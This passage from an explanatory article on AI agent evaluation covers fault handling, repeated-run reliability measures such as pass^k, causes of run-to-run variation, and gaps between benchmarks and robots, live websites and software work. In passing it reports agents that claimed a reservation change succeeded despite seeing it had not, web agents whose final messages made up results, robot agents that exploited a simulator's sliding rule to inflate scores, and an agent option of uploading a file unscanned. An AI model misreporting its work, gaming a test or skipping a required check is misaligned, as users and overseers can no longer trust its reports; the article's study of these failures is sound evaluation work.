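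He and colleagues caution against treating all 101 cases as agents ignoring evidence. Only 17 of these agents had seen the unchanged reservation before they relied on the report. Another 27 saw it later, and 57 never saw it. The interface also affected whether agents re-read the reservation. Removing a cue to do so reduced the runs in which they re-read it from 61 to 18 out of 115, and increased the runs in which they relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

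### Repeating a failed call or keeping an outdated plan

Endless retries seem less common than unnoticed faults. In 129 of Kaynar and colleagues' 1,535 runs with persistent faults, the agent repeated a visibly failing call three or more times. Of those 129 runs, 11% ended correctly, 7% ended with a confident wrong answer, and 82% ended with the agent reporting the failure or giving no result. Some models persist too long. When Wang, Hager and colleagues left only useless functions available, Qwen 2.5 generally failed to recognise that the task was impossible, while Llama 3.3 was much more willing to stop.

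There is less direct evidence about outdated plans. In He and colleagues' reservation experiment, 17 agents saw the unchanged record before relying on the false report, and 14 of them still claimed at the end that the change had gone through. Gaia2 includes tasks in which new information should change the plan, such as when a friend replies with a different meeting time. The best score on these tasks was 42%, but the score doesn't separate failures to update the plan from other mistakes.

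### Faults that agents handle better

Agents cope best with temporary faults that come with a clear error message. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents answered correctly in 55–60% of runs with timeouts, network errors or locked databases, even though each retry had only a 50% chance of working. These averages include two much older Llama models, so current agents probably do better. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that irrelevant extra information and vague instructions did relatively little harm.

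Agents can also correct themselves when they discover a fault late. Of the 27 that saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false report, 26 no longer stood by the report at the end. A late correction doesn't undo what they had already done or told the customer.

Kaynar and colleagues' test prevented agents from changing a file's permissions, which helps explain why permission errors look like the hardest fault in their table. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 10% to 82%, while the smallest Llama model reached only 4%.

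Whether an agent should make such a repair depends on what its user has authorised. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it but finds that the scanner is down. The agent could use another scanner or upload the file without scanning it. A test that checks only whether the file was uploaded would count both as successful recoveries.

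## What repeated runs of the same task show

An agent can produce different results on repeated runs of the same task. With the same instruction, tools and starting records, it may process a refund correctly on one attempt and refuse it on the next. A test that runs each task only once can't reveal this variation.

Suppose two agents take a test of 100 tasks. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each one. The steady agent always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. Both average 80%, and a single run of each looks much the same. A second run would distinguish them, because the steady agent would repeat every result while the erratic agent would get a different result on about 32 tasks (100 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

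Anyone who deploys an agent needs to know whether it is steady or erratic. A company could give a steady agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with an erratic agent, which may fail at any task.

### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The evaluator averages each metric over the tasks. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

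| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

Real agents mostly fall between these extremes, though some come close to the steady one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, which means it solved each of those tasks either every time or never.

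An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators for a task with n runs and c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 when b is larger than a. The second formula is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 62%. Only one pair contains two failures, so its estimated pass@2 is 98%. Both formulas require at least k runs, so one run per task gives no estimate of pass^2.

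With few runs, raising the observed success rate to the power k gives, on average, too high an estimate of pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this method after running each task five times. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run, the true pass^5 is 33%, but the estimate from five runs averages 48%.

Pass^k also depends heavily on k. An agent that solves every task 99% of the time has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^20 of 82%, so scores with different values of k aren't comparable.

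### The sampling error of a single run

The usual standard error of a success rate p over N tasks is √(p(1 − p)/N). For an 80% success rate on 100 tasks, it is 4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points. If two agents each take such a test once, their scores need to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the agents task by task can lower that threshold.

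This error combines two kinds of luck. One is the choice of tasks, since a different 100 might have been easier. The other is how each run happened to go. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on task i, the variance of a single result splits into

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of 0.16 comes entirely from differences between tasks for the steady agent and entirely from variation between runs for the erratic one. Repeating each task reduces only the error due to variation between runs. Twenty runs per task reduce the erratic agent's standard error from 4 points to 0.9, while the steady agent's stays at 4, because more runs of the same 100 tasks don't show how it would do on others.

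Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that an agent has to fix, using two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of word choice. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points, so a 2-point gain reported from a single run may be due to chance.

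Detecting a true difference of δ points between two agents with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 16σ²/δ² full runs of the benchmark per agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. A 10-point gain can be detected with one run per agent. These figures apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, and the gain may or may not hold on other software.

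A stable average can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding test points. The model's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet it passed only 15 test points every time, failed one every time, and had varying results on the other 16.

### Why the agent varies when the environment does not

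The most obvious cause of variation between runs is the random sampling of each token (a word or fragment of a word). But results still vary when the temperature, which controls this randomness, is set to zero, even though that should make every run the same. With one of the harnesses, the standard deviation for the model Qwen3-32B rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature zero.

The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 101. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds up the numbers inside the model. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally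 likely, they can change which one ranks as most likely.

A single different token can change the rest of a run, because the model conditions all its later output on that token. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to fix a fault in Django, a web framework, by adding a method to its Paginator class.

1. The first 93 tokens were identical.
2. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.
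3. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. The second searched the whole directory.
4. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file. The second read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

Runs of the same task diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 with normal sampling and token 56 at temperature zero. These runs are typically many thousands of tokens long.

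Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of tasks with normal sampling and 20% at temperature zero. The setting made no clear difference to Devstral-2, a stronger model. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to make results repeatable may be testing a weaker agent than the one people use.

Training may be a better remedy. Abichandani and colleagues trained small models by rewarding them for behaving equivalently on separate runs from the same point. They report that progress on tasks varied less in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and that final progress improved in all eight.

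### Separating the agent's variation from the environment's

Before measuring partial observability or non-determinism, an evaluator has to remove runs that failed for unrelated reasons. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes runs in which the account ran out of credit, the test computer stopped working or the agent made no tool calls. Excluding runs with no tool calls is risky, because the agent itself may have caused the failure.

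The evaluator can reset the environment to the same state, fix its seed and repeat the task, so that any remaining variation comes from the agent. Repeating this with several seeds shows how much variation the environment adds. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with half of the seeds and 50% with the other half. Its overall success rate is 70%, and the variance of a single result is 0.21. The variance between runs with the same seed averages 0.17, so the agent accounts for about four fifths of the total and the environment for the rest.

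Simulated users complicate this, because a fixed seed no longer guarantees the same reply once the agent phrases a question differently. An evaluator can still measure the simulated user's own randomness by replaying one conversation to a fixed point and sampling the next reply many times.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers two further causes, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan. An agent will look unreliable if it alternates between two reasonable readings of an instruction and the test accepts only one. The remedy is a clearer instruction. The paper judges a remedy by counting the tasks that move into or out of the group the agent solves every time, which is more informative for an evaluator than a change in the average.

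The agent can account for a large share of the variation in scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports five runs of each of 432 combinations of task and agent set-up. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that repeatability is only one part of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They define twelve metrics in four groups.

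| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing on every run? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Stated confidence and actual success |
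| Safety | How much harm do its mistakes do? | Frequency and severity of broken rules |

Outcome consistency on a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The main predictability metric is the Brier score, here 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is 90% confident of success but fails scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging it in could hide a rare disaster.

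One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. The first, GAIA, tests general assistants, and the study used 165 of its questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents, and the study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The study set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. However, the simulated customers in τ-bench and the live web pages in GAIA can also vary, so the consistency scores don't reflect the agent alone.

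Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents chose similar types of action on each run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with injected tool faults but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. The faults occurred with a probability of only 0.2, so a retry would usually have worked, which was not true of most of the faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected.

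Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the current scores. It covers models as recent as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but none from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations. *HAL*, the wider Princeton leaderboard it belongs to, has paused adding new models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.79 reliability on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.89 on the other.

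The table compares the least and the most accurate agents on the leaderboard.

| | Least accurate | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from how the scores are calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already close to its maximum, so it had little room to rise. The predictability score, which accounts for most of the gain, depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.32 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, even though its confidence would be no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

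The consistency scores are therefore better evidence for the main finding, and they differ by only 0.05 in the table. But an agent that fails a task every time gets full credit for consistency. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most other agents on the leaderboard. Before a recent repair, a missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task with a spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent. The repair also stopped agents from finding the answers in a stored file or on public websites.

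An error in the metric made early versions of the results look worse. The original formula gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five counted as complete inconsistency. The corrected formula gives that case 0.36.

In *New Paper*, an essay on the preliminary results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

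### Twenty attempts at office work

ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test with 507 tasks, repeats each task far more often. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one in which a customer wants a quiet hotel room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference and the customer's exact preference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. A program then checks the records, so the agent fails if it only tells the customer that it has made the request. The other tasks cover shops, car insurance, a bank and office support. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records.

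In the first release, 12 models attempted each task 20 times. GPT-5.4, which had the best average, solved 128 tasks every time, never solved 45, and had mixed results on the other 334, about two thirds of the test. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) later added newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The table uses both sets of results.

| Model | Average success | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
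| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first release) | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (first release) | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 have almost the same average, but Kimi solved more tasks at least once, while Opus had more tasks that it solved in every run. Claude Opus 5, the leader among the newer models, is much more consistent than GPT-5.4. Its average of 66.5% is only about a point higher than GPT-5.4's, within the margin of error, so a single run would probably have shown a tie, but its pass^20 is 47.5%.

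The standard errors in the later results support this. With 507 tasks, a single run at Opus 5's success rate would have a standard error of 2.1 points, and using 20 runs reduced it only to 1.9. For Kimi-K3, which averaged 57.4% with a pass^20 of 17.6%, using 20 runs reduced the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.6. This implies that differences between runs account for about a fifth of the variance of a single result for Opus 5 and about half for Kimi-K3. For both models, some of this variation between runs comes from the simulated customer.

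Repeated runs can also reveal changes that aren't due to chance. Opus 4.6 averaged 37.9% in the first release and 32.1% in the later results. With about 10,000 attempts each time, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of nearly 6 points on the same tasks, so something in the test or the model's settings had probably changed.

### Repeats mixed with new questions

These models struggle to complete office workflows even once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same problem with questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four. Each family consists of one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

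The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires success across repeated tries and the variants in a prompt family, they averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. All five got at least one correct answer in every family.

Much of this drop is expected when an agent has to be right several times. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure matters to users who need every answer to be right, but it isn't evidence of a new weakness.

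The exam also mixes repetition with changed questions, so it measures something different from ThinkingBox's pass^20. A model can fail a family because it is erratic or because it always misreads one of the four pictures. Running each prompt many times would distinguish these causes. Consistent misreading may be common, since Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

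### When variation does no harm

Agents often reach the same correct result in different ways. In the hotel task, one run may open the support ticket first and another may open the booking first. ThinkingBox accepts both because it checks the final records, but Rabanser and colleagues' metric for the order of actions would give the agent a lower score for the difference. A fixed order makes an agent's work easier to audit, but for many tasks it has no other value. Rabanser and colleagues note that variety is part of the purpose of a brainstorming tool.

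Varied outcomes can be useful if attempts are cheap and someone can check the results. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of the software tasks on an average attempt and 53% at least once in five attempts. It solved only 16% all five times, but a programmer with good tests might care more about the 53%.

The check has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones. If 34% of attempts are correct, 91% of accepted results are correct. If only 5% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted results are wrong, and more retries won't improve that proportion.

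Retries also have to start from a clean state. ThinkingBox restores the records before each of its 20 attempts, but a real company can't undo a payment or a message to a customer so easily. A second attempt may have to deal with a booking that the first cancelled by mistake, so pass@20 can overstate what retries would achieve in practice.

Some inconsistency is harmful even when the average error rate is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies it on two. Customers with the same claim would get different answers, and the airline could face complaints or legal action.

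## Test scores compared with robots, live websites and deployed agents

Robots allow the closest comparison between a test and the real world, because a team can scan a room and run the same agents in both the room and its scanned copy. The two sets of scores may differ because of hidden information or chance, but also because the tasks are different, the grading is stricter, the camera images look unfamiliar, or the agents have seen the test's questions during training (contamination).

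### One room and its scanned copy

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine PointNav agents in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and in a scanned copy of it. They arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts and ran each agent three times on each of five routes per layout. This gave 405 runs on a LoCoBot robot and 405 in the Habitat simulator. The robot runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total. A laser scanner measured the robot's position with an average error of about 7 cm, so the agents always knew roughly where they were, as in version 1 of the Habitat test.

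The researchers then calculated the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. With essentially the same settings as the 2019 Habitat Challenge, the correlation was 0.18 for success and 0.60 for SPL, which also accounts for path length. In the SPL rankings, 9 of the 36 pairs of agents were in a different order on the robot than in the simulator.

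The figure for success is so low partly because all but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. When almost every agent scores close to 100% on a test, whatever the reason, the scores can't predict which agents will do better elsewhere.

In this case, one reason was that the agents had learned to exploit how the simulator handled collisions:

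1. An agent touching a wall or a box moves forward at an angle into it.
2. Habitat slides the agent along the obstacle to a new position.
3. When it calculates SPL, Habitat counts only the straight line between the old position and the new one, even if that line passes through space where the agent could not go.
4. The same move on the robot triggers a bump sensor, and the robot stops.

Agents could therefore take shortcuts in the simulator that left the robot stuck. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the simulated tests, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The agents' average SPL in the simulator was 67% with sliding and 52% without it, compared with 57% on the robot. Sliding had made the scores too high and the ranking less reliable.

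Nine agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the lower correlation and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the higher one. The researchers also chose the best simulator settings using the same nine agents, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new agents. The agents' paths also show them exploiting sliding, so the case against it doesn't depend on these correlations alone.

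### Why a simulator without noise predicted better

Kadian and colleagues found their best settings by trying sliding on and off with 11 levels of movement noise, from none to the full errors that other researchers had measured on a LoCoBot. The best predictor had no noise and no sliding.

The original settings had no movement noise either, so the entire rise from 0.18 to 0.844 came from the collision rule, which is deterministic. The robot's average SPL was 5 points higher than that of the noise-free simulator with sliding turned off, so random wheel errors don't seem to have lowered the real scores much. Other differences between the room and its simulated copy could have hidden some of the effect.

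It may seem odd that leaving out the noise gave better predictions, since real wheels are never exact. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model didn't match conditions in the room. The model draws a separate random error for each move, whereas a real robot might pull slightly to the same side all day. There are at least two other possibilities:

- The agents could correct their course because they had a good position sensor. In Datta and colleagues' simulated buildings, movement noise cost an agent with an exact sensor only 2.4 points, so there may have been little for a noise model to reproduce.
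- Noise makes the simulated scores themselves less certain. Each agent had only 45 simulated runs, and extra luck in those runs tends to lower a correlation.

The result therefore says little about how much noise a simulator should have when the robot lacks a position sensor.

Flaws in the scan can also make a simulator predict badly. When the researchers removed 5% of the triangles in the copy's surfaces, the correlation fell by 23%.

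Noise during training changes the agent rather than the test. The nine agents differed in their sensors and training, and the table gives their SPL on the robot.

| Training conditions | Depth camera | Depth estimated from colour images | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, sliding on | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Half the measured noise, sliding off | 59% | 53% | 33% |
| Full measured noise, sliding off | 74% | 66% | 44% |

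Agents trained with full noise had the best results for two types of sensor but a much worse result for the colour camera. The average across the three sensors was 61% both with full noise and with none. The table can't show whether training noise helps, because the noise-free agents had also trained with sliding and each cell represents a single trained agent.

### Searching for objects in six homes

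Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent a robot into six unfamiliar homes to find objects such as a couch, a toilet or a television. They compared three ways of controlling it, with about 60 searches each:

- **Modular.** Software recognises objects in the camera image and marks them on an overhead map. A learned policy uses the map to choose where to look next, and a planner drives the robot there.
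- **Classical.** The robot builds the same map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area, whatever it is looking for.
- **End-to-end.** One neural network turns the sensor readings directly into movements, with no map.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success in the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

All three methods had to handle the same hidden floor plans, as well as real wheel errors that the simulator left out. The modular and classical robots performed at least as well in the real world as in simulation, so these conditions alone can't explain the end-to-end robot's sharp drop in performance.

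Gervet and colleagues blame the difference between simulated and real images. An object recogniser trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in the simulator and 0.10 in the real world. One trained on real photographs fell from 0.50 in the real world to 0.35 in the simulator. The modular robot can use the recogniser trained on photographs without retraining anything else, because the policy that chooses where to look takes only the map as input, and maps are much the same in simulation and reality. The end-to-end network takes the images themselves as input, so an unfamiliar image can disrupt every movement.

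However, the 77% and 23% figures come from different versions of the network, so the fall from one to the other is not a fair measure of the loss. The researchers trained four versions and tried each ten times in one home.

| End-to-end version | Simulated benchmark | One real home |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's standard camera, recogniser trained in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| Same, with the robot's camera settings | 71% | 0 of 10 |
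| Same, with a recogniser trained on photographs | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| Same, without reinforcement learning after imitation | 48% | 3 of 10 |

The last version ran in all six homes and succeeded 23% of the time, 25 points below its own score in simulation. The 54-point gap comes from comparing that 23% with the 77% an earlier version scored in simulation. The earlier version ran in only one home, and might have done even worse across all six.

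The simulator ranked the four versions in roughly the reverse of their real order. This is more worrying than a general drop in scores, because someone who chose a version by its simulated score would have picked one that never succeeded in the home. However, each version was tested on ten searches, and three successes against none would happen by chance about one time in five if the two versions were equally good.

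The effect of the images also remains somewhat uncertain, because Gervet and colleagues didn't isolate it by testing an end-to-end network that saw only object labels in place of colour images. They also left movement noise out of training because Kadian and colleagues had found it harmful, although the results in that study were mixed. Wheel errors may disrupt an end-to-end network more than a robot that replans from its map after every step.

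Grading had the opposite effect, because the simulator failed the modular robot whenever it stopped at a suitable object that nobody had labelled. Gervet and colleagues counted 157 of the 1,093 episodes as successes for this reason. Without this correction, the robot's simulated score would have been 67%, which is 23 points below its real success rate. Scanning had also made some of the simulator's objects unrecognisable and some of its passages too narrow, problems that the real homes did not have.

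Depth sensor errors caused five of the modular robot's six failures in the homes. Some errors closed off a doorway on the map. In other cases, reflections in a mirror or television screen led the map to contain a second bed or no television. These are distorted observations, as described by a POMDP, and a benchmark with perfect depth readings can't produce them. But they account for only about 8 percentage points of lost success. Adding noise to the simulator doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers trained their end-to-end network with Habitat's general model of depth errors, it did worse on the robot.

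### Robot arms that simulators rank correctly

More recent simulators can predict some robots' results well. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) present more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and a benchmark of eight tasks, including picking up an object and opening a drawer. They compared policies' success at picking up objects in simulation with results from 752 real trials in RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories evaluate the same policies on their own robots. The correlation was 0.96 for the scores and 0.98 for the rank order.

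The simulated rooms were not copies of the laboratories, so this agreement can't come from matching every visual detail. The policies' training may partly explain it. Most of the training data for the π models, the main family in the comparison, came from real robots. These models had no chance to learn to exploit flaws in the simulator, unlike the agents that learned to slide along Habitat's walls.

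The comparison covers few policies, and their abilities differed widely. A high correlation is easier to reach when an early model is compared with a much better successor than when several models are nearly equal. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated and real success rates are the same. Partial credit was given in the real trials, whereas the simulator counted a pick as a success if the arm lifted the object by at least 1 cm. For opening and closing drawers and doors, Kim and colleagues had fewer real trials, and the agreement was less certain.

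Small choices in the test could still change how two models compared. π0.5 was ordinarily 14 points ahead of π0, but the gap shrank to less than 1 point when the instruction used wording common in the models' training data. That change in wording involved neither hidden information nor chance. Covering the wrist camera, which did hide information, lowered π0.5's success rate to 2%, and covering the external camera lowered it to 20%.

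### Web agents on an easier and a harder test

For software agents, the best-known large gap in scores is between two tests on live websites, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, and had people grade the results of six agents.

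| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56% |
| SeeAct | 31% |
| Browser Use | 30% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29% |
| Agent-E | 28% |

Operator and Browser Use both had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager, but their scores on the new test were 31 points apart. Browser Use did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

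It would be easy to read this as a fall from a tidy test to the untidy web. But WebVoyager also uses live sites, which are as changeable as the new test's. The causes must lie mainly elsewhere, and Xue and colleagues give evidence for several:

- **Easier tasks.** WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. The researchers built a basic agent that typed a query into Google and looked for the answer behind one of the links. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from the new test.
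- **Different rules.** In the new test, every agent started on the relevant site and had instructions not to use Google Search. An agent that had relied on the shortcut lost it.
- **Lenient grading.** WebVoyager's automatic grader, when it used GPT-4o, agreed with people on only 74% of runs in the new test. It often believed an agent's final message even when the agent had made up the result.

The scores by difficulty support the first explanation. On easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90% of the time and Operator 83%, close to the old WebVoyager results. The six agents' average success rate fell by 32 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 points from medium to hard.

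Most of Operator's mistakes also involved information it had. In 58% of its failures, it omitted or wrongly set a filter or sorting option, for example by choosing the wrong price range when the instruction stated the right one. Another 20% were navigation errors, some of which may have happened because the agent never found a feature of the site. Pop-ups lengthened some failed runs, but the researchers don't estimate how many failures pop-ups caused.

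Changes to websites affected the test more visibly than the agents. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, which dates from 2023, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference solutions. They also left sites that block automated visitors out of their new test, so it can't record the failures people will see when they ask an agent to use those sites.

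Grading can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. The paper reproduces results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs graded by people. On tasks from WebArena, which uses private copies of websites, the official rules passed 31% of Claude 3.7's runs, whereas people judged 55% successful. For GPT-4o, the figures were 26% and 42%.

Later results on the new test are hard to compare with earlier ones. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 combinations of model and harness was GPT-5 with SeeAct, at 42%. That is well below Operator's earlier 61%, but the sites had changed by then and the two evaluations may have used different grading. With 300 tasks, each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so most of the leading combinations were effectively tied. All of these agents are more than a year old, and the newest models probably do considerably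 better.

### Messier software tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has looked for a similar gap in software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted this curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

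Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon, about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 207 days since 2019.

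These tasks are tidier than most jobs, so the researchers scored all but the shortest ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that take people equally long. The researchers also read failed runs and noted that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

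Yet success rose at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If messiness lowers success by a steady amount, a tidy test overstates what agents can do now but still measures their rate of progress correctly, and it dates each level of ability only some months too early. Suppose messiness lowers a model's success from 50% to 40% on tasks at its horizon. The researchers found that models can do tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks are about five times shorter than at 50%, which implies a slope β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With that slope, the messy tasks are as hard as tidy tasks 1.6 times as long. With a doubling time of 207 days, models would reach 50% success on the messy tasks less than five months later.

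The analysis doesn't isolate the effects of hidden information or chance. Most of the 16 factors could make a task harder for other reasons, and those about a changing environment are combined with novelty and limited resources in a single score. Even the messier tasks had to allow automatic scoring, which excludes much ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues say that progress could be slower on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job.

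The adjustment for length could also be imperfect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data on 228 tasks, finds that how long a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If messy and tidy tasks differ in length within that range, part of the apparent effect of messiness may be due to length.

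A smaller experiment shows how much prior knowledge of a codebase can matter. METR took several problems from its own software, which the models could not have seen in training, and gave them to the people who maintained the code and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Agents and contractors both started without the maintainers' background knowledge, so the gap between a maintainer and an agent may partly reflect a lack of information that a new human employee would share.

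### How much of the difficulty comes from complexity

Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, tried to measure what makes an office task hard for an agent. In its 134 cases, the agent acts as a personal assistant and uses simulated email, calendars and other services that keep their state between actions. They labelled each case with whichever of six complexity factors applied, and ran 17 models three times per case. The table gives the average change in score, in points out of 100, for the four factors with a published figure.

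| Complexity factor | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The work spans several services | −11.6 |
| The user leaves part of the goal unstated | −17.4 |
| Something changes during the run | −17.0 |
| The agent must check its result again after a change | −20.6 |

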